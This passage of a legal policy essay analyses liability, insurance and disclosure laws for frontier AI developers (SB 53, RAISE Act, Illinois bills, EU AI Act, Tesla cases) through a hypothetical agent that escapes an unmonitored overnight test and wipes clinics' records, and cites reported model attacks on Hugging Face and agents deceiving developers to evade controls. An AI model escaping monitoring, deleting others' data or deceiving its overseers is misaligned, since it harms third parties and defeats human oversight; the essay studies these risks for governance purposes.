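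Developers might also prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. Larkmoor could stop its agents from deleting files on strangers' computers, which would have saved the clinics' records, but leave the agents just as able to escape. Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that liability could have this effect, so he would make punitive damages depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is the right thing to measure, but the jury would have to estimate it too.

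### Compulsory insurance

Legislators could also require developers to carry insurance. Weil proposes that the required coverage should grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and that a developer couldn't deploy the model unless it bought that coverage or raised enough capital to cover itself. An insurer is likely to be more cautious than a developer's founders. It would also charge for the risk as soon as the model was in use, so Larkmoor would have to pay a premium this year instead of facing a possible judgment in seven years.

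Insurance can't make companies bear the cost of their risks without liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticise a draft state report for suggesting that insurance could do so on its own. If victims can't make Larkmoor pay, its insurer won't have to pay either, and can't justify charging a high premium.

The main objection is that nobody sells enough cover. Weil told Filan that he understood the largest policies to be around $10 billion. If the $10 billion developer bought that much, victims could collect $20 billion, and the facility would reduce expected awards by $16 million a year. Even if the premium reflected the whole saving, the developer would still decline. A law that required $50 billion of cover might therefore force every developer without large reserves of its own to close. Some people would welcome that, but they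 should probably argue for it openly instead of calling it an insurance rule.

Weil would have courts start by assuming a low limit on how much insurance a developer can buy, then revise it in light of evidence. If a developer showed that it could buy $100 billion of cover, only harms above that amount would count towards punitive damages.

Insurance can also make a company less careful. If an insurer can't tell whether Larkmoor has built the facility, building it won't lower Larkmoor's premium. But Larkmoor could lose its cover if it answers the insurer's questions falsely, and that risk may deter it more than a fine would.

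Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear liability as a model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the government can carry the remaining risk, but that no regulator could write rules that would make a highly capable AI system safe. In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he also proposes paying part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund and announcing the new rules before the first case. The early announcement matters because companies respond to what they expect to pay, and a rule that a court invented after the accident would have come too late to get the facility built.

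### Three cases over Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's actual conduct offers a rough comparison with the model. Investors, a state regulator and crash victims brought cases against the company over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", which can steer and brake but need an attentive driver.

| Case | Outcome | Cost to Tesla | What Tesla did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' fraud suit | Dismissed in 2024; dismissal upheld in December 2025 | No damages | No apparent change |
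| California advertising case | Violation found in December 2025 | No fine; a 30-day suspension avoided | Changed product names |
| Benavides, an injury suit | Jury verdict for the victims in August 2025, now on appeal | About $243 million, if it survives | Settled similar cases |

In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the investors challenged what Tesla and Musk had said about the technology's safety, abilities and timetable from 2019 to 2023. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them on both falsity and scienter. The judges took Musk's safety claims to mean that a driver using the technology was safer than a driver without it, not that the car drove more safely than a person. At least half of his forecasts about full autonomy were clearly opinions, and the investors hadn't shown that he didn't hold them. Tesla's warnings that progress might be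 slow also made fraud less plausible. In the model's terms, p was close to zero, so the size of the penalty hardly mattered.

The California DMV objected to two Tesla product names and to a claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It didn't need to show that Musk had lied or that anyone had lost money. An administrative judge agreed about "Autopilot", placing the name in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and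 gave Tesla 60 days to act before suspending its licence to sell.

Tesla chose the least burdensome way to avoid a suspension, which was to change its product names. It had already renamed one product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its accusations in November 2023, and by February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It then sued to overturn the ruling (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). Tesla had been using the names since 2014 and 2016, and had argued that the DMV had tolerated them for too long to complain (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations*, 2023).

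The model would have predicted the name change, but this was an easy test because changing the names was Tesla's only realistic way to comply. Its cars could not drive themselves, and it could not have afforded to make the old names true.

The Benavides case began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S at about 62 mph when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that McGee was watching, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The jury put Tesla's share of the victims' losses at $42.6 million and added $200 million in punitive damages.

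Tesla may never pay the full $243 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to cancel the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Chamber argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. Even $243 million is less than Tesla's average daily revenue in 2024.

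The verdict still seems to have changed how Tesla handles lawsuits. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) notes that the company had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. Within weeks of losing, it settled two more cases over fatal crashes, according to Reuters' *Tesla settles two 2019 California autopilot crash lawsuits* (2025). It settled others in 2026. Tesla had also settled some cases before the verdict, so the verdict may not explain all of the later settlements. The terms are confidential, so other companies can't easily learn what a fatal crash costs.

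It is much less clear that the verdict made the cars safer. Tesla does not appear to have announced any design change in response. But the crash involved a 2019 car, and Tesla had already strengthened its driver-attention checks in December 2023, when it recalled about two million vehicles after the federal road safety regulator investigated. For these cars, the clearest safety improvement came from regulation, though injury suits already under way may have added to the pressure on Tesla.

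The Chamber warns that verdicts like this one will lead companies to leave out useful safety features. In January 2026, Tesla stopped including automatic lane-keeping as standard on new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America, but its need for revenue and the subscription target in Musk's pay award explain that decision better than fear of liability does. Buyers could still get lane-keeping by subscribing to Full Self-Driving for $99 a month, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). A company that feared liability for driver assistance would be unlikely to steer its customers towards a more ambitious version.

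Statements by Tesla and Musk that had not helped investors' claims later helped those of crash victims. One of the two main questions at the Benavides trial was whether Tesla's marketing justified punitive damages, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by WSHB, a law firm that defends companies. In a later case, the family of Genesis Mendoza, who died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, alleged that he had trusted the system too much because of what Tesla and Musk said about it. According to Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, the judge found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and let the misrepresentation claim proceed, and Tesla settled before trial.

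Tesla's case differs from that of Larkmoor, whose victims had never read its website. If a driver looks away because a product's name suggests the car can cope, the false impression helps cause the crash, and a more accurate name may prevent later crashes.

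## Choosing what to penalise in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

California's legislature has tried both kinds of liability for frontier developers. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have penalised them mainly when their carelessness hurt people or was about to. After Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, the legislature passed SB 53, which penalises developers for making false statements, failing to file required reports or failing to follow their own plans, and leaves injury claims to the ordinary courts. New York and Illinois have since adopted much of SB 53, while the EU also fines developers for unsafe conduct.

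### California's move away from harm

The final text of SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The largest penalties would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could then have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. Judges could also have disregarded a corporate structure designed to limit liability, so Larkmoor would have gained little by moving its overnight tests into a thinly funded subsidiary.

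Newsom's veto message said little against liability. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous, and ignored smaller ones that might be as risky. Critics had also warned that a fixed computing threshold would go out of date, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which adds that later state bills moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy. SB 53 kept a computing threshold and dropped the liability, which is nearly the reverse of what the veto message asked for. (It did follow the recommendations of a working group that Newsom set up afterwards.)

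Legislators weakened SB 53 further in its last weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, and added an exception for false statements made in good faith. They also made risk assessments confidential when they cover models that developers use internally. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can owe it.

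### What SB 53 penalises

Suppose Larkmoor trains models using more than 10²⁶ operations and earned $2 billion last year. That makes it a "large frontier developer" under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which sets the revenue threshold at $500 million. The law prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large ones also may not mislead people about whether they are following their safety frameworks.

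"We monitor every test of our models" is not obviously a statement about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control. Larkmoor would argue that it was describing routine laboratory practice. The state would reply that watching tests is how a developer notices a model evading its control, and would probably win if the tests involved frontier models.

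The state doesn't have to prove scienter, but the exception covers a statement made both in good faith and reasonably under the circumstances. If Larkmoor's chief executive trusted a faulty dashboard that she had no reason to doubt, the exception probably applies. If she approved the sentence without asking anyone whether it was true, she may have believed it honestly but not reasonably. SB 53 is therefore stricter than securities fraud law and more lenient than the FTC's deception test, under which good faith is no defence.

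No such exception applies when a large developer breaks its own framework. If Larkmoor's framework promises to monitor every test, Larkmoor may be excused for the statement on its website because of the dashboard, but not for the nights when it didn't monitor tests. Lawyers therefore have more reason to weaken a developer's promises than its descriptions, which seems backwards for a law that relies so heavily on those promises.

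The $1 million maximum applies to each violation, but it is not yet clear what counts as one. Larkmoor ran unwatched tests on 122 nights between 1 March and 30 June. It could owe up to $122 million if each night is a separate violation of its framework, or up to $1 million if a court treats the whole period as one failure. Anyone drafting a similar law could avoid this uncertainty by adding a sentence that defines a single violation.

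The penalty also applies only to large frontier developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller ones too. Larkmoor, with revenue of $400 million, could break the ban without being fined under SB 53. It might still be sued under the Unfair Competition Law, since SB 53 leaves other remedies intact. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court let consumers base such a suit on a federal banking law they had no right to enforce directly.

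Larkmoor might not have to report the July accident to the state. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and wiping the dental records caused neither. An incident could also count without an injury if an agent deceived its developer to get round controls and its behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, but nobody was there for the Larkmoor agent to deceive.

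No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public yet, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under older laws. The state's first annual summaries of incidents and employees' reports are due in January 2027, but officials must anonymise them, so they may not show which companies had problems.

### Protecting the people who can see the logs

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, as Connecticut also requires. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her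 anyway. She can sue the company herself and recover her lawyers' fees if she wins.

However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Larkmoor's head of safety qualifies, but the night-shift server technician, who is probably the first to notice that nobody is watching, may not. Legislators removed contractors from the protection late in the process, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, although developers often hire outsiders to test their models.

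California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected violations of law, but leaving a test unwatched is not itself illegal under SB 53. If Larkmoor's framework promises monitoring only "where appropriate", the technician may have no violation to report, so a vague framework weakens the whistleblower rules as well as the penalty. Unlike the False Claims Act, SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward.

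### New York's retreat and Illinois's audits

New York's RAISE Act was originally much closer to SB 1047. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble the law California had enacted. The amended Act does not include the ban on release.

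New York's Act remains somewhat stricter than California's SB 53. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

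Illinois has the same penalties and the same 72-hour deadline. The false-statement rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is nearly identical to California's, including the good-faith exception. Illinois added a requirement that large developers commission an independent audit every year from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, SB 315, and only five senators and no House members voted against it, according to the Daily Herald.

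The auditor can see unredacted documents and any other material the audit reasonably requires. It must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Those duties include following the framework and not making misleading statements, so an auditor at Larkmoor should compare the website with the overnight logs, which would probably take an afternoon.

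An audit of this kind is only as demanding as the framework. If Larkmoor promised "appropriate" monitoring, the auditor could hardly fail the company for monitoring two-thirds of its tests. Larkmoor also chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the findings. Illinois set no specific penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, whereas the amended SB 1047 would have set one. There may also be few suitable auditors. Latham & Watkins expects financial auditors to lack expertise in AI safety, and AI safety researchers to lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

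### Fines for misleading the European Commission

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not the developer has promised to do so. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In practice, developers have a good deal of say in how they meet these duties, since they can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice under which they write their own frameworks.

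Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer for an intentional or negligent breach, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if the developer gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. For Larkmoor, with revenue of $2 billion, the maximum is $60 million.

The Act is more lenient towards other AI companies that mislead regulators. Article 99 generally caps fines for this at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, compared with 3% or €15 million for most substantive breaches and 7% or €35 million for prohibited uses of AI. It seems sensible to treat developers of general-purpose models more harshly, because the Commission depends so much on what they tell it.

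These fines for misleading information don't cover statements on Larkmoor's website, which fall under European consumer law. But the Commission could ask Larkmoor what share of its tests a person or an alarm monitors, and could fine it for a false answer even if no agent ever escaped. The Commission has used a similar power in merger reviews. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for saying, during the review of the WhatsApp takeover, that it could not reliably match users' accounts across the two services, although its staff knew this was possible. The Commission had not relied solely on that answer when it approved the takeover, and the approval stood.

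The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and no such fine appears to be public. It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to tests of a model that the developer has not yet placed on the European market.

### The laws sorted by ground

| Ground | Law | Duty | State of mind | Maximum penalty | Who enforces | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
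| False statement | California's SB 53 | Not to mislead people materially about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | None to prove, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | Not for the penalty |
| False statement | New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Broadly the same | Broadly the same | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | No |
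| False statement | EU AI Act | Not to mislead the Commission when it requests information | Intent or negligence | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Commission | No |
| Broken published plan | California's SB 53 | To follow the company's own framework | None | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | Not for the penalty |
| Broken published plan | New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | The same, with annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | None | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | No |
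| Unsafe conduct | EU AI Act | To assess and mitigate systemic risk and secure the model | Intent or negligence | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Commission | No |
| Harm | SB 1047 (vetoed) | To take reasonable care against critical harm | Negligence | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, plus damages | Attorney general | No |
| Harm | Ordinary tort law | Depends on the claim | Negligence, or none under strict liability | Damages | Injured people | Yes |

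None of the three state laws penalises unsafe conduct or harm in itself. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that lawmakers should start by requiring openness because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. This is a good argument against requiring a particular kind of test facility, but a weaker one against a general duty to mitigate risk, which needs no rewriting when the technology changes.

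The last row matters a great deal to victims. The California and Illinois laws both state that the new duties do not limit existing rights and remedies, so Larkmoor's clinics can still sue for negligence. Another Illinois bill would have barred victims of the largest disasters from bringing such suits.

### Illinois's offer of immunity

State senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by its model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

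Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, explains that critical harms meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The immunity did not cover smaller harms, so a developer whose carelessness killed 99 people could have faced ruinous damages, while one whose carelessness killed 100 might have owed nothing.

OpenAI backed the bill, saying its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil, who wants tort law to play a larger role in governing AI, told Munis that OpenAI's approach was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that the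 law usually makes companies pay for harm from highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind.

The critics were right that SB 3444 required little. Larkmoor could have published a protocol promising "appropriate" testing and qualified for the bill's protection the same day. A developer rich enough to pay in full for the invented $50 billion accident saved $40 million a year in expected damages by building a $20 million test facility. Under SB 3444, that saving would disappear unless a court found the company reckless. Recklessness normally requires awareness of the danger, so Larkmoor's managers would have had another reason not to ask how many tests ran unwatched.

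The EU route was more demanding, but no developer would have had to take it when it could simply publish a protocol instead.

The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), where bills often fail. SB 315 became law instead. OpenAI also supported that bill, which leaves victims' existing rights unchanged.

### When immunity might be worth granting

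Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a better version of the bargain. A government would authorise private bodies to set safety standards and check whether developers met them. Developers that chose to join would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of their models, but would lose that protection if the body withdrew their certification. The government could revoke the authority of a body that did its job badly.

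American law already has an exchange of this kind for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot bring state tort claims over the safety of a device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process, unless the manufacturer broke the federal rules. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each such review. The agency spent only about 20 hours on each device that took a quicker route, in which the manufacturer mainly shows that its product resembles an existing one. Many devices reach the market this way, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Court had let patients sue over one of them. The Court based its reasoning on the wording of the statute, but the result is roughly what one would want, since manufacturers get protection only after somebody has examined the product thoroughly.

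The best argument for offering immunity to AI developers is that it can secure oversight that a legislature can't easily write into law. State legislators don't know what a good overnight test looks like, and a private body could revise its standards every few months. Developers might accept real inspections in exchange for protection from unpredictable juries. The public would also lose less than it seems to, because a developer with $10 billion can't pay for a $50 billion disaster anyway, and lawsuits over misuse are hard to win.

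But the public gives up the lawsuits at once, and whether it gets good standards depends on who sets them. If several private bodies compete for developers' business, each has a reason to be lenient. Before 2008, credit rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. A government could revoke a lenient body's authority, but it would first have to notice the leniency while relying on that body for most of its information. Lawsuits are also one of the few ways outsiders get to read a company's internal documents.

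Immunity also does not compensate the injured. The Price-Anderson Act guarantees victims of a nuclear accident some money, whereas the synopsis of SB 3444 mentions no compensation fund. A legislature that tries the exchange should probably require such a fund, limit the protection to harms that the inspections address, and withdraw it from a developer that falls short of the standard. Immunity for a published plan alone would be hard to justify, because California already requires the plan and offers nothing in return, and New York will do the same from January 2027 and Illinois from 2028.

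### OpenAI's request for stricter rules

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

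This would add the ground for liability that the state laws lack, and Larkmoor could not escape such a rule by rewording its framework or its website.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to propose the new duties. It said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it would benefit if its rivals had to pay for monitoring too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the costs could become a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might be necessary. His objection would be weaker if the duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, like most of SB 53, because they would then mainly burden companies that can afford overnight staff. Despite OpenAI's commercial interest, the proposal looks better than anything in the current state laws.

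### What Congress could override

Congress may displace the state laws before anyone has tested them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

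Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would move federal law towards penalising unsafe conduct, and perhaps harm as well.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would probably all count as laws targeting the development of AI models, but the clinics' negligence suit relies on a general duty of care that isn't specific to AI. Whether the suit survived could depend on whether the federal statute overrode state "requirements", a word the Supreme Court read in *Riegel* to include duties that judges impose in tort cases. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a federal statute overrode any state "law or regulation" on boat safety, but the family of a woman killed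 by a boat's propeller could still sue the manufacturer because the Court took that phrase to mean rules made by legislatures and agencies. A drafter who wants to keep tort suits should therefore avoid the word "requirement" and preferably add a clause that expressly preserves them.

If the statute creating the federal duty of care let only the government enforce it and also overrode state tort law, the clinics would have nobody to sue, however careless Larkmoor had been. If the statute preserved state suits, the clinics could cite the federal duty as evidence of what a careful developer does, which might make their case easier to prove than it is now.

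None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

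## Drafting a disclosure duty that vague wording cannot satisfy

California, New York and Illinois let developers write the plans that bind them, so Larkmoor could satisfy all three laws by promising "appropriate" monitoring. A legislator can keep this approach and make vague promises much less useful by specifying what a developer has to state and in what terms.

### Facts, definitions and dates

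The easiest claims to test concern facts already in a company's records, such as how many tests it ran and how many of them a person watched. The public would rather know whether a model is safe, but a developer required to answer that question will write that it believes the remaining risk is low, and nobody will be able to prove otherwise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. She works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more concrete evidence. The problems she describes are a good reason to require figures, even while experts disagree about what the figures mean.

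A statute can list the facts developers must disclose or impose a general duty to disclose anything important. The general duty covers dangers that legislators did not foresee, but it lets Larkmoor decide that its overnight tests are unimportant. A list leaves less to the company's judgement and makes developers easier to compare, though it will omit some important facts. The best compromise is probably a list that an agency can revise every year, plus a duty to disclose any risk that staff have reported to the directors as serious. Developers should be allowed to answer "none" or "we did not measure this", but they should have to answer every item, because otherwise they will again have an incentive to stay silent.

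The list should include models that the developer hasn't released. Outside evaluators used to see a model mostly in its final version, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so checking the final version could not have caught it. Larkmoor's agent escaped from an internal test too.

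Investors could challenge Cruise's "Level 4" claims because a published scale defined the term. Where the AI industry has no definition, a statute can supply one. Without it, Larkmoor will call a test "monitored" if software stored a log that nobody read. A better definition would depend on what the monitor can do, such as whether it can notice an escape and stop the test within five minutes.

When a rule sets a threshold, companies have a reason to stay just on the right side of it. American food labels may show 0 grams of trans fat when a serving contains less than half a gram, so someone who eats four servings can consume nearly two grams from a product labelled as having none. Something similar happened in August 2026, when Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports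 that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence would be very hard to prove false, but many readers probably imagined something well short of two. A duty to publish the estimate and the range around it would have prevented this.

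The developer also needs to give the test, result, date and model version behind each claim. Without them, "our monitoring catches 95% of escape attempts" might describe a weaker model that the company retired a year ago. Because a model changes throughout training, testing every version is impractical. A drafter could require a new test after a defined change, such as a large increase in training or access to a new kind of tool, and otherwise make the developer state which older version it tested. Under this rule, Google would have had to name the tests it was relying on when it released the Deep Think update.

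### Ambiguous and abandoned promises

OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed over GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI's framework was arguably ambiguous, and OpenAI chose the reading that required less of it. A law could make developers resolve such ambiguities before release, either by publishing an interpretation or by asking a regulator for one. Larkmoor would then have to announce in February that "monitored" includes tests nobody watches. This works only for ambiguities that somebody has noticed, and an agency with ten staff might take months to answer a question.

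The alternative is to read an ambiguous commitment against the developer. Courts have long read insurance policies this way because the insurer wrote the policy and could have been clearer. Under this rule, OpenAI would probably have needed the disputed safeguards against misalignment. Developers would have a reason to look for ambiguities themselves, but also to write shorter plans, so the rule is useful only if the statute specifies what a plan must contain.

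Fairness is also a problem because companies should know in advance what the state can punish. Courts also usually resolve doubts about a penal law in the defendant's favour. The statute should therefore state the rule expressly and limit it to readings a reasonable outsider would adopt. For a first dispute, an order to comply may be fairer than a fine.

A precise commitment does little if the developer can withdraw it the day before breaking it. ARI points out that SB 53 lets a company do this by publishing an updated policy, and New York's deadline for justifying a change falls after the change. A stricter law could require 30 days' notice before a weaker commitment takes effect. The notice would give the old and new wording, the evidence for the change, and the name of any model that would breach the old wording. Naming the model matters most, because readers could then tell whether the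 developer changed the commitment because it had learned something or because it was about to break it. Stronger commitments could take effect immediately.

The main argument against such a rule is that lawyers will advise developers not to make promises they can't easily withdraw. A drafter can't solve this problem without requiring some commitments from every developer. Developers may also need to replace a faulty safeguard within hours, so the law should allow emergency changes with notice afterwards.

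### One assurance rewritten

Suppose Larkmoor's website states, "We test our models in secure, monitored environments." A statute that required scope, measure, period and exceptions might produce this instead:

> From 1 April to 30 June 2026, we ran 1,200 tests in which model 4.1 or 4.2 could use software tools. In 800 of them, the test was monitored from start to finish by a person or an alarm that could stop it within five minutes. The other 400, all run overnight, had no such monitoring. We blocked internet access in every test except the 30 listed in the annex. On 12 May, an outside security firm tried 50 times to reach the internet from a blocked machine and succeeded twice. We have fixed one of the two routes it used.

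No marketing department would volunteer this, which is why the law would have to require it. Larkmoor could still hide a good deal.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that would prove it false | What Larkmoor could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 tests | Computing bills for 1,500 test runs | Tests of model 4.3, or risky work that it calls "research" |
| 800 watched tests | Records of a night when someone had switched the alarm off, or a drill in which stopping a test took 20 minutes | One tired person watching 60 screens |
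| Internet access blocked, with 30 exceptions | A network log showing a connection from a test outside the annex | How dangerous the 30 exceptions were |
| Two successes in 50 attempts | The security firm's own report, if it counted more | An easy set of attempts, or an earlier round with worse results |
| One route fixed | A repeat of the attack that still works | How long the other route will stay open |

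A drafter can close some of these gaps by covering every model above a set size, defining a test by what the model can do rather than by what the company calls it, and requiring companies to disclose the results of every round of attacks. A company could probably keep finding new gaps as the legislature closed old ones. Even so, someone at Larkmoor would now have to invent a false figure, and an engineer with access to the logs could immediately recognise it as false.

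### Protecting candour

The rewritten claim also gives the dental clinics' lawyers an admission that Larkmoor left 400 tests unwatched. If the law offers no protection for such admissions, developers will answer as narrowly as they can.

SB 53 already excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Such an exception is sensible, since a company misled by a faulty dashboard shouldn't face the same penalty as one that lied. But managers could avoid checking a figure and then claim good faith. To claim the exception, Larkmoor should have to produce a record, made before publication, of who checked the figure and how. It should also have to correct the figure soon after learning that it was wrong.

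Confidential reports let a developer tell a regulator about a weakness without telling attackers. As Pao and colleagues explain, New York's RAISE Act will require confidential summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, and a warning within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law bans materially false or misleading statements in either. But Larkmoor could put all its embarrassing information in the confidential version and later argue that the state knew and did nothing. A similar argument helps contractors under the False Claims Act, where the government's continued payment despite knowing of a breach suggests that the breach was immaterial. A drafter can reduce the problem by stating that receiving a report is not approval of what it describes, and by making confidentiality expire after a year unless the developer justifies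 an extension.

Some laws go further and reward people for reporting themselves. American pilots who report a mistake to a programme run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if the mistake was not deliberate and involved no crime or accident. Without these conditions, Larkmoor could leave its tests unwatched every quarter, report this each time, and never pay a penalty.

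Pao and colleagues warn that reports to regulators may become benchmarks in securities suits, and their clients will respond by keeping those reports vague. A legislature could bar plaintiffs in damages suits from using the report itself but still let them obtain the underlying logs and question the engineers. American hospitals have had a similar privilege since 2005 for information they send to patient safety organisations. Some have claimed it too broadly. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court rejected a hospital's attempt to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep anyway.

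The bar should never apply in a case about whether the report was false. Otherwise, nobody could use the report to prove that it contained a lie. The bar would also force the clinics to pay lawyers and experts to rediscover what Larkmoor had already told the state. I would limit the bar to facts that the company reported before any accident, since those are the ones it could most easily have withheld.

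### Who checks the figures

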